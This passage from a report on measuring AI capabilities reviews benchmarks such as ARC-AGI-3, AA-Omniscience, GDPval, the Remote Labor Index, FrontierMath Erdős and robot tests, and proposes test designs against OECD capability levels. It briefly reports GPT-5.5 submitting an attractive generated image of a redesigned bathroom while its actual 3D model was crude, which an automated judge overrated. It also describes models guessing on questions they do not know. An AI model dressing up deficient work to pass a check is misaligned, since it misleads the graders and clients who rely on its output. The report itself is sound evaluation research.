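up to a cap slightly above the human standard. If the human figure is 10 moves and the system needs 20, it earns 25%. If it needs 100, it earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. The human figure is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. Because it leaves out those who gave up, a typical person falls well short of 100%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

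At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* finds from replays of the games that models often identified the effect of a single move correctly but drew false conclusions about how the whole game worked. By the end of July, The Decoder had reported a score of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The September result below comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

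| Model | Published | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from earlier moves and summarise a long history instead of losing it (compaction). For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. It scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, while its best score with the standard harness was 62.7%.

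OpenAI had found the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. The harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and its oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. With retained reasoning and compaction, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's runs in September confirmed that memory handling makes a very large difference.

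This weakens the OECD's method of rating a system's learning by its design. Both runs used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, yet one version of the system learned much better than the other. An analyst who looked only at the model would have given both versions the same rating.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Measured by moves, AI now learns these games more efficiently than people do, but this measure doesn't count computation. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

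The models may have practised on similar games, since ARC Prize can hide its games but can't control what developers use in training. In its early trials, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Near-perfect scores across 55 hidden games are difficult to explain by such narrow preparation.

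ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence for one part of level 4, learning by exploring unknown surroundings. Its games always respond to the same move in the same way, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A system playing them also has no people to learn from and no reason to remember anything once a game is over. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but Faisal reports that it will focus on inventing new ideas, so it may not cover these gaps either.

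### Work repeated over days

Much human learning happens on the job, where people do similar work every day and gradually make fewer mistakes. A test of this could place an AI assistant in a fictional company for ten working days. Each morning it receives 40 new expense claims, and each evening a clerk returns its mistakes with corrections. The company's rules are invented, and some are unwritten.

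Suppose the assistant decides 60% of the claims correctly on day 1 and 90% on day 10. A copy without the earlier experience then judges the day 10 claims. If the copy scores 62%, experience added 28 percentage points. If it scores 88%, the later claims were easier and the assistant learned almost nothing.

The company could also change a rule on day 8. A good learner would drop the old rule after a few corrections and keep the others. A system that only saves each correction as a note might find both versions of the rule and apply the wrong one. Level 4 explicitly includes changing environments, so this part of the test matters as much as the rise in the score.

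The AI system doesn't have to wait ten real days, because its stored files don't fade overnight the way human memory does. A delay matters for the system because a new session begins and other material accumulates in between, and a tester can produce both within an hour. A human comparison group would still need the full ten days, which makes it the expensive part of the test.

### Delayed recall

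*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists long-term memory storage as one of ten abilities that together define human-level AI. The list is taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test data. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100.

The ten points for memory storage cover three kinds of memory. Associative memory, worth four points, covers links between unrelated things, such as a face and a name from the day before. Meaningful memory, worth three, covers the gist of stories and events. One question is about the main conflict in a film the user showed the system last weekend. Verbatim memory, also worth three, covers exact recall, such as of an address from earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues scored working memory, the ability to hold and use information in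 active attention, as a separate ability.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 out of 10 for memory storage, although their totals were 27 and 57. GPT-5 also scored 0 for adaptation, a one-point item with tasks such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The framework describes tasks that people check by hand, not a fixed set of questions, so other testers might have awarded a point or two. Zeros in all three parts of memory storage still show a severe weakness in the systems of that time.

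Newer memory systems have probably made those zeros out of date. Compaction preserves what matters from a long history. Faisal describes an approach that won first place for papers in the 2026 ARC Prize contest. Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a record of everything it had seen and done, which it could search by writing code. If such a record survived from one session to the next, the model could easily find yesterday's address. But the ARC-AGI-3 scores measure memory within a single game, so they can't be used to update the figure for recall after days.

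Search helps less when nothing in a request signals that there is something to look up. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks in which a system has to apply a user's preferences consistently without a reminder. If someone mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a cake recipe on Friday, the system must recall the allergy unprompted. A good delayed-recall test would mix such requests with direct questions. It would also ask about some events that never happened, to catch invented memories, and put every question to a fresh copy of the system, with no memory of the earlier conversations, to see which answers it can guess.

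### Calibration

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. One common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better. The three invented systems below each answer ten questions and get six right.

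| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.33 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on five, 20% on the other five | 5 of 5, then 1 of 5 | 0.085 |

For system A, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.33. System B is perfectly calibrated, since it gives 60% confidence and gets 60% right, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. System C is slightly underconfident in its first five answers but much more useful, because a user can rely on those and check the rest. A test should therefore report both whether confidence is accurate overall and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

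### Declining to answer

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer no lower than a blank one, so a model gains by guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that removes this incentive, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind it, scores models on an index from −100 to 100 that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and treats refusals as neutral. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20 would score about 20, but it would score 50 if it also declined the 30 it got wrong.

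The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In the example the rate is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. Rates varied widely among leading models in late 2026. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort), 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

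A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is useful or gives few wrong answers. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. Each model's rate is also calculated over a different set of questions, the ones that model doesn't know. Suppose one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 10 of the remaining 20, while another knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 15 of the remaining 60. The first has a rate of 50% and the second 25%, yet the second gives more wrong answers. The late-2026 figures do show that readiness to guess varies widely among the most capable models, so high general ability doesn't guarantee good metacognition.

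AA-Omniscience tests only one of the three dimensions in the OECD's scale, a system's ability to judge how likely it is to know a fact or solve a problem. It doesn't test the other two, which are monitoring progress and changing strategy during a task, and working out what information a problem requires. On the dimension it does test, it records only whether a model answered or declined, so a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure look the same if both answer. Level 4 also specifies unfamiliar domains, whereas the benchmark's questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources. At level 5, declining would often be the wrong response, because the system should find the answer, delegate the job or ask for help.

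### Noticing missing information

Testers could base a test for the third dimension on the OECD's paperwork example. They would prepare 100 applications, 50 of them complete and 50 missing one essential document. The assistant must process the complete ones and, for the others, ask for the specific document that is missing. An assistant that always asks would catch every gap but also raise a false alarm on every complete application. Testers can correct for this by taking the share of gaps found and subtracting the share of complete applications that triggered a false alarm. The assistant that always asks then scores 100% − 100% = 0%. One that finds 45 of the 50 gaps and raises 5 false alarms scores 90% − 10% = 80%.

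Some applications should lack only an irrelevant document, so that an assistant cannot succeed by counting pages. For level 4, the forms should follow rules that the assistant has never seen and has to find out from the office concerned, because it could otherwise rely on a memorised checklist.

### Self-monitoring or surface cues

A model might score well on such tests without monitoring itself. It may have learned that questions about obscure villages or minor court cases are often answered wrongly, and decline them on topic alone. The OECD team concedes that genuine metacognition is hard to distinguish from such shortcuts, in humans as well as in AI. People also judge what they know partly by how familiar a question feels.

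In familiar fields, the difference may not matter much to a user as long as the shortcut works. It matters at level 4, because a cue that was reliable for geography questions may be useless in a field that is new to the system. A test that claims to reach level 4 therefore has to show that the system relies on more than surface cues, and several controls can help.

The most direct control is to train a second, simpler program to predict whether the system will answer each question correctly, using only the question's wording, and compare those predictions with the system's own confidence. If the program predicts correctly for 80% of the questions and the system's confidence does so for 81%, the confidence adds almost nothing to what the wording already predicts. If the system's figure is 95%, it is probably using information about its own knowledge that isn't in the wording.

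Testers can also pair two questions that look alike, such as questions about equally obscure villages, when the system has repeatedly answered one correctly and the other incorrectly in earlier trials. A system that bases its confidence on surface cues will be equally confident about both.

An even stronger test changes what the system knows or can do and keeps the question the same. Testers could teach it invented facts about half of a set of fictional towns, then see whether its confidence rises for those towns only. The OECD's eclipse example allows a similar control for abilities. The assistant gets the same request twice, once with access to email and once without. It should notice whether it has access before it promises to send the file, and the request contains no cue about which case it is in. An assistant could pass by checking its list of tools. This is a very simple form of self-monitoring,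 but it counts because the answer depends on the assistant's own state.

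## Tests for language, social interaction, creativity and unstructured problems

Testers can score most tests of memory and calibration against known answers, but someone has to judge a wedding speech or the handling of a tense meeting, or observe its effects, which is slow and expensive. The gaps in existing tests reflect this difficulty. The OECD found thousands of language tests, relatively few benchmarks for the full complexity of social interaction and no comprehensive one for creativity. It lists five to ten AI benchmarks for each level of problem solving, but notes that tests often omit the unspoken knowledge and everyday context that experts rely on.

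| Scale | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Dialogue that depends on context, in speech and text, in many languages including some with little written material | Style, tone and humour in real-life settings; learning any language from a small amount of data |
| Social interaction | Deciding when to interrupt a group; noticing that a student has lost interest | Fitting into any social setting; learning new norms; describing a scene from another person's perspective |
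| Creativity | A wedding speech that is funny, personal and appropriate | A fashion style that dominates the market, from a system that chose to create it |
| Problem solving | Working out what needs solving in a complex social setting, in everyday life and some professions | Problems that span several fields and affect one another; resolving conflicts and detecting bullying |

### Conversations and unfamiliar languages

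The OECD's language experts sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field, such as translation and question answering. Performance on a type of task often matches one level of the scale, but that level can change when researchers make the task harder. Fixed sets of texts work well for testing typical level 3 tasks, such as scoring essays, but much less well for testing live dialogue, where each remark depends on the last.

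To test live dialogue, a programme could pay people to phone the system with an errand, such as redirecting a neighbour's parcel. Some callers would be sarcastic, change their minds or refer to something they said ten minutes earlier. Human call handlers would take a random half of the calls for comparison. The score would be the share of errands with the correct outcome. Callers' ratings would be a poor substitute, because a friendly voice can satisfy a caller even if the parcel later goes to the wrong house.

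Many multilingual tests are versions of English ones. Global-MMLU-Lite, for example, adapts the exam questions of MMLU to a range of languages and cultural contexts. It can show whether a model answers exam questions in Swahili, but not whether it can follow a conversation. The OECD warns that benchmarks have linguistic and cultural biases against under-represented languages. Native speakers should therefore write the tasks from scratch and grade the answers. The programme should also publish a score for each language, because an average can hide failure in a few of them. A system that scores 95% in 35 languages and 20% in five others has an average of 86%.

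*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) describes a good test of learning a new language. Language models received a grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and some translated sentences, and then had to translate new sentences. The test uses chrF, which measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

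Those scores are too old to describe current models, but the design is still sound because the person and the models had the same materials and almost nothing else to learn from. However, the sentences can end up in training data once they are public, so a standing programme would need a new language for each round. Linguists describing a language for the first time could perhaps supply one, if its speakers agree to the test. Translation is only part of level 5, and a short conversation with a native speaker would be a harder and better final task.

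One requirement of level 4 is that continuous learning should allow major new versions without significant changes to a system's architecture. A test of this kind can't check that requirement, because it describes how developers build a system, which a tester can't observe in a conversation.

### Simulated partners and real people

The OECD's social interaction scale has seven dimensions. Three describe the setting: whether the system has a body, remembers past encounters and has a distinct identity. The other four are skills in communicating, handling emotions, perceiving social cues and solving social problems. The experts themselves rated well-known systems on each dimension.

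Most current tests that come close to measuring social interaction use simulated customers. Artificial Analysis runs τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the AI agent and the customer must both act to fix a technical fault, so the agent must guide the customer through some steps. It also runs τ³-Banking, in which the agent must find information in a large, disorganised collection of documents while serving a bank's customers. Simulated customers are cheap, and every system can face the same ones. But they are probably more patient and consistent than real customers, and a cold or tactless agent can still score well by solving the customer's problem.

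Barres and colleagues noted that it is still unclear whether simulated people are valid substitutes for real ones. A programme could test this by running the same six systems on the same errands, once with simulated partners and once with paid volunteers. If the systems rank in the same order both times, simulation is good enough for a ranking. But it might still inflate every score, and because a capability level depends on the score itself, the programme would then need real people at least for the final rating.

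Using real people in tests creates a different problem. The OECD points out that people tend to believe an AI system is socially responsive even when it isn't. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human-like character, they picked it as the person 73% of the time. The model imitated a person well, but this doesn't show that it could calm an argument or notice that someone had stopped listening. A better test would measure the effect on the people involved, such as whether the two sides of a dispute reach an agreement and still keep to it a month later.

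To test how well an AI system helps a group make decisions, testers could use the hidden profile task from social psychology. Four people have to choose between two job candidates. The facts they all share favour candidate A, but each person also knows something the others don't, and all the facts together favour candidate B. Groups often discuss only what everyone already knows and choose A. The AI system would join as a fifth member with no private facts, so it could help only by getting the others to share what they know. Suppose 30% of groups choose B without a fifth member, 50% with a skilled person in that role and 45% with the AI. The AI then raises the share of groups choosing B by three-quarters as much as the skilled person does. Testing each system with 50 groups for an hour each would take 200 hours of participants' time, not counting any comparison groups.

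Deciding when to interrupt is cheaper to test, at least at first. Testers could pause recorded meetings at 200 moments and ask the system whether to speak or wait. Ten people experienced in chairing meetings would answer the same question, and the test would keep only the moments on which at least eight agreed. That rule makes the scoring reliable but removes the ambiguous moments, which are what level 4 is about. A recording also can't show how people would react to an interruption. The recorded test is therefore best for ruling out weak systems before an expensive live test.

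### Whether social ability needs a body

A system without a body loses credit on the OECD's scale. The OECD's reasons for placing GPT-4o only at level 2 include its lack of a body, its limited social perception and its lack of a sense of identity. Some of the level descriptions also mention gestures, which a text-based system can't make.

The OECD has a reasonable case for including the body in its scale, because its standard is the full human ability and people communicate a great deal through posture, distance and touch. A nurse uses all three to calm a frightened patient. If the scale ignored the body, a chatbot could reach level 5 and still be unable to calm a patient in these ways.

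But much social interaction happens at a distance. A crisis counsellor on a phone line needs unusual social skill, even though callers can't see them. Working by phone doesn't make the counsellor less socially capable. The scale also seems to confuse having a body with being able to see one. Level 3 includes interpreting body language, for which a system needs a camera but not a body.

A single number therefore hides what text-based systems can do, and this distorts the OECD's exposure measure too. If the lack of a body keeps the social rating low, jobs that people do by phone and email will look less exposed to AI than they are. The simplest remedy is to publish two results, one for interaction at a distance (text, voice and video) and one for interaction in person. A robot and a chatbot could then no longer both be rated 2 for opposite reasons. The in-person test could reuse some tasks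 from the remote one, but it would also depend on movement and touch, which need their own physical tests.

### Expert judges of creative work

According to the OECD, recent creativity benchmarks are each specific to a single field and focus on how effective and diverse a system's outputs are. This covers only the lower part of the OECD's creativity scale. Levels 1 to 3 concern the product, which should be valuable at level 1, also novel at level 2, and also surprising at level 3. From level 4, the process matters too, and a system has to refine its work until it suits the occasion.

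Level 4 corresponds to the creativity of the general population, so a test of it can compare the AI system with ordinary people rather than great artists. Testers could give the system and 50 people the same notes on a couple's life and ask each for a wedding speech. Judges would then rate all the speeches without knowing the source of each.

Psychologists have an established procedure for judging creative work, the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Experts in the field rate each work independently, in random order and relative to the other works. They use their own sense of creativity and are given no definition, which avoids having to choose among the hundred or more that the OECD counts. The ratings are useful if the experts largely agree, and panels typically reach a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement.

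Such figures can give a false impression of how far any two experts agree. If r is the average correlation between two judges and k is the number of judges, then

reliability of the panel's average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten judges and a weak correlation of 0.3 between pairs, the reliability of the average score is 3 ÷ 3.7, or 0.81. With three judges it falls to 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 0.56. A programme should therefore publish the number of judges and the correlation between pairs as well as the reliability of the average.

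Members of the public are cheaper to use as raters than experts, but their ratings may measure something different. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had ten experts and 106 non-experts rate 205 poems. The non-experts agreed poorly with one another, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at only about 0.2. A leaderboard based on public votes may therefore show which system's work is most popular, but not which is most creative.

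Expert judges who agree can still be wrong if they share a bias, such as preferring polished prose or marking down anything that reads like a chatbot. Removing the authors' names doesn't help if judges can tell from the style which works came from AI. Testers should ask the judges afterwards to guess which works those were, and check whether the works they guessed got lower ratings regardless of who wrote them.

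Rating one work at a time also hides repetition. A system might write a charming speech built around a missed train and then reuse the missed train for every couple, and a judge who saw only one of the speeches would rate it highly. The judges should therefore also see 20 speeches by the same system for 20 different couples. The testers should search for close matches in published work, since an expert can mistake an idea from an unfamiliar source for an original one.

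Expert ratings can't establish that a system has reached level 5. It takes years to find out whether a style will dominate the market, and the outcome depends on advertising and luck as well as on the design. Level 5 also requires a system to act on its own goals, and a finished novel doesn't show whether its author chose to write it.

### Samples of professional work

A work-sample test consists of real or realistic pieces of professional work, graded the way such work normally is. It is the best approach available for testing problem solving in the professions. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy, and 220 of them are public. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one task, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, showing every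 microphone and loudspeaker and listing all the inputs and outputs.

According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, GDPval's graders are experts who compare a professional's work with a model's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better or call a tie. At the launch in September 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, the figure for GPT-5.2 was 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*).

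Later results are harder to compare with human performance. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but compares models with each other. It gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model (1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−266/400))), but the ratings don't show how either model would do against a professional. The next two models were within ten points of Opus 5.5 and the margin of error was about 26, so the top three were effectively level.

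The Remote Labor Index contains longer and more varied freelance jobs. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The average project therefore took a professional at least 25 hours. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

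| Test | At launch, 2025 | Latest result | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | A professional's work |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | – | 1866 (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) | Other models' work |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, 2026) | A professional's work |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a result of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 of the 240 projects. The increase is steep, though some of it came from a better setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved it or the budget ran out. Newer models than Fable 5 have since appeared, so 15.8% is probably below what AI could do by December 2026.

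How well GPT-5.2 appears to solve problems depends strongly on the work used to test it. It scored 70.9% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests count a tie as a success. GDPval consists mainly of office work, while many projects in the index involve animation, 3D models or audio.

Testers also can't sort such projects into difficulty levels by how long they take people. On the Remote Labor Index, AI succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. The Center for AI Safety observes that models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finished some jobs in minutes that take people hours.

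Grading is the main expense, and replacing human graders has gone badly. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human results for earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents still operate 3D software poorly. The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it can track relative progress between rounds of human grading.

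The grading rule matters as well as the grader. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 private legal tasks, gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented claim, even if the work meets every listed criterion. A client would judge the work the same way, whereas averaging the criteria would hide the error.

### Problems without a brief

High scores on work samples would still not establish level 4, which requires a system to identify the problem before solving it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three such tests and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. Someone has already written a brief and collected the files.

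Testers could give the system access to a fictional company's emails, calendars and complaints and, instead of setting a task, tell it only that customers in the north are unhappy. The planted cause might be that a new warehouse manager never receives the weekly delivery plan because a colleague who wanted the job has left the manager off the mailing list. The system would earn some credit for finding that the manager doesn't receive the plan, more for noticing the rivalry, and most for a proposal that solves the delivery problem without humiliating either person. Expert judges would need to score only the proposal, because the testers already know the other two answers.

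Microsoft AI has already run a similar kind of test with medical cases. It describes the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI made the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

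An ordinary exam question includes the relevant facts, so the test-taker can see what matters. In an interactive case, a doctor has to ask about recent travel to learn of it. The test therefore measures information gathering as well as reasoning, and it is still easy to score because each case has a known diagnosis. The AI's large lead on the very hard cases is partly due to the comparison group, since a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the AI also did clearly better on those.

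The study is strong evidence for the professional part of level 4, but a simulated case leaves out much of the social part. Real patients may be embarrassed, forget things or want to please the doctor. Medical schools already use trained actors to examine students. Such actors could also test the system by playing patients who mention their drinking only after it has gained their trust.

### Unsolved problems

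A test that compares AI with professionals becomes less informative once AI nearly always wins. Unsolved problems don't have this limit. Their answers can't leak because nobody has them, and a solution is by definition something people had not achieved. However, solutions can be difficult to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) described running a model on ten research problems set by mathematicians and noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

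A mathematical proof can be written as code in the programming language Lean, and a computer can then check that every step follows from the ones before. Checking a new proof this way doesn't require an expert who understands it or anyone to judge its quality.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). No set of exam questions could have shown this ability to solve open problems.

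However, the release lacks the fixed, public set of tasks that a benchmark needs. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model is very unlikely to have become five times worse, so the lists of problems must have differed. OpenAI did at least disclose how many problems it tried. Willison (2026) noted that when OpenAI published ten proofs in the summer, it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

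The release also can't be used to compare systems. OpenAI ran one unreleased model and published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. It used a different procedure, probably with far more computing, for a major advance on the Riemann hypothesis than for the other results. Another laboratory comparing its own model would have no common list of problems, budget or procedure.

The release also has no single rule for what counts as solved. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, explains that readers must first check what the code proves. The blog, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts about 38 of 290 results whose code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, the code for the manuscript on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves a corollary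 instead. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a benchmark would have to count such a case as unsolved or score it separately. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code, which shows the value of full checking.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI launched in September 2026, provides most of what the release lacks. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, picked 68 conjectures that were important and apparently difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe giving every model the same conjectures and budget.

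| | OpenAI's release | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 4,000, set by OpenAI | 68 public conjectures, chosen by Bloom |
| Systems | One unreleased model | Five models at launch |
| Run by | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Limits | No common limit; about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average | One attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture |
| Counted as a result | Full or partial solutions, with or without Lean | A checked Lean proof or disproof of the exact conjecture |

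Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first scores. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five, but this cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It tried one of those five problems four times and solved it twice, so a score based on a single attempt depends partly on luck.

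The 3% is also far below what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release. The benchmark score is lower partly because a model has to write its whole proof in Lean within the budget, which can take more work than finding the proof. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain a theorem that the proof relied on. The score therefore depends on both finding a proof and writing it in Lean.

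Unsolved problems also vary in difficulty. Specialists worked on some Erdős problems for decades without solving them, while others stayed open because hardly anyone tried them. Nobody has measured how much human effort went into each one. A solution to a neglected problem may show only that AI put more effort into it than people had, so Bloom's selection matters, although it is subjective.

Mathematical discoveries can also provide evidence of creativity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". Both use a technique Sauer had applied in earlier work. Sauer's opinion is informed, but he knew the author was an AI system and wrote within days of the release. A panel that rated AI and human proofs of similar importance, without knowing which were which, would give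 stronger evidence.

Even a perfect score on such problems would be weak evidence of a high level on the OECD's problem-solving scale, which depends heavily on how much work it takes to turn a situation into a clear problem. At levels 1 and 2, the problem is already stated in precise terms or in the usual concepts of its field, as a conjecture in Lean is. Proving the conjecture may take more mathematical skill than any person has, but it requires none of the social judgement or everyday common sense that separate levels 4 and 5 from the rest.

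## Tests for vision, manipulation and robot autonomy

Physical tests depend less on expert judges than tests of speeches or meetings do, because anyone can see whether a robot has put a plate in the cupboard. They are still scarce, because every trial takes a robot, a prepared scene and several minutes. Researchers have therefore built their largest robot tests in simulation, where the winning success rate in one household contest rose from 12% in 2025 to 48% in 2026. It is much less certain whether robots would do as well in real kitchens, because few studies have run the same tasks in both settings.

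### Levels 4 and 5 on the three scales

| Scale | Level 4 | Level 5 | Evidence the OECD found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Large changes in lighting, shape and appearance; telling similar objects apart; combining several visual tasks | Everything human vision can do, including learning new objects | 120 applications: three at level 4, none at level 5 |
| Manipulation | Rigid and flexible objects in heavy clutter, within tight time limits but more slowly than a person; unloading a dishwasher | Any object in any surroundings, as fast as a skilled person; helping someone dress | 11 benchmark tasks at lower levels; nothing that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively |
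| Robotic intelligence | Long tasks in changing surroundings; knowing its own limits; cooking with whatever is available | Clarifying vague instructions; refusing unethical tasks; home help for people with disabilities | Few benchmarks; competitions, published research, workshops and interviews |

The OECD experts drew the 120 vision applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly reliably. Half were at level 2. The experts also rated 32 component abilities, such as motion analysis, and found a similar pattern. They based their ratings on their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o.

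A sample of applications is weak evidence about the limits of AI vision, because developers build a product only as well as its job requires. A postcode reader, for example, needs only level 1 vision. The scarcity of level 4 applications may partly reflect customer demand. A proper test would run one system on widely varying scenes to show where it fails.

### Why physical tests are scarce

Anyone can download a language benchmark, but a manipulation benchmark requires objects, a robot and a room, and two laboratories rarely have the same ones. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out that even robots of the same model differ slightly in manufacture, and that layouts and lighting are hard to reproduce. A robot that has learned to grasp a cup from one camera angle may miss it if the camera is moved.

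Trials are also slow. The final test of the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, has 100 tasks with 20 starting arrangements each. Human operators took just under six minutes per task on average, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, testing one entry on one physical robot would take about 195 hours, plus the time to tidy the house before each of the 2,000 trials.

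The OECD adds that very few physical benchmarks have leaderboards that compare systems over time. A laboratory that replaces its robot cannot tell how much of a higher score comes from better software unless it runs the old software on the new robot.

### Standard objects and contests run as measurement

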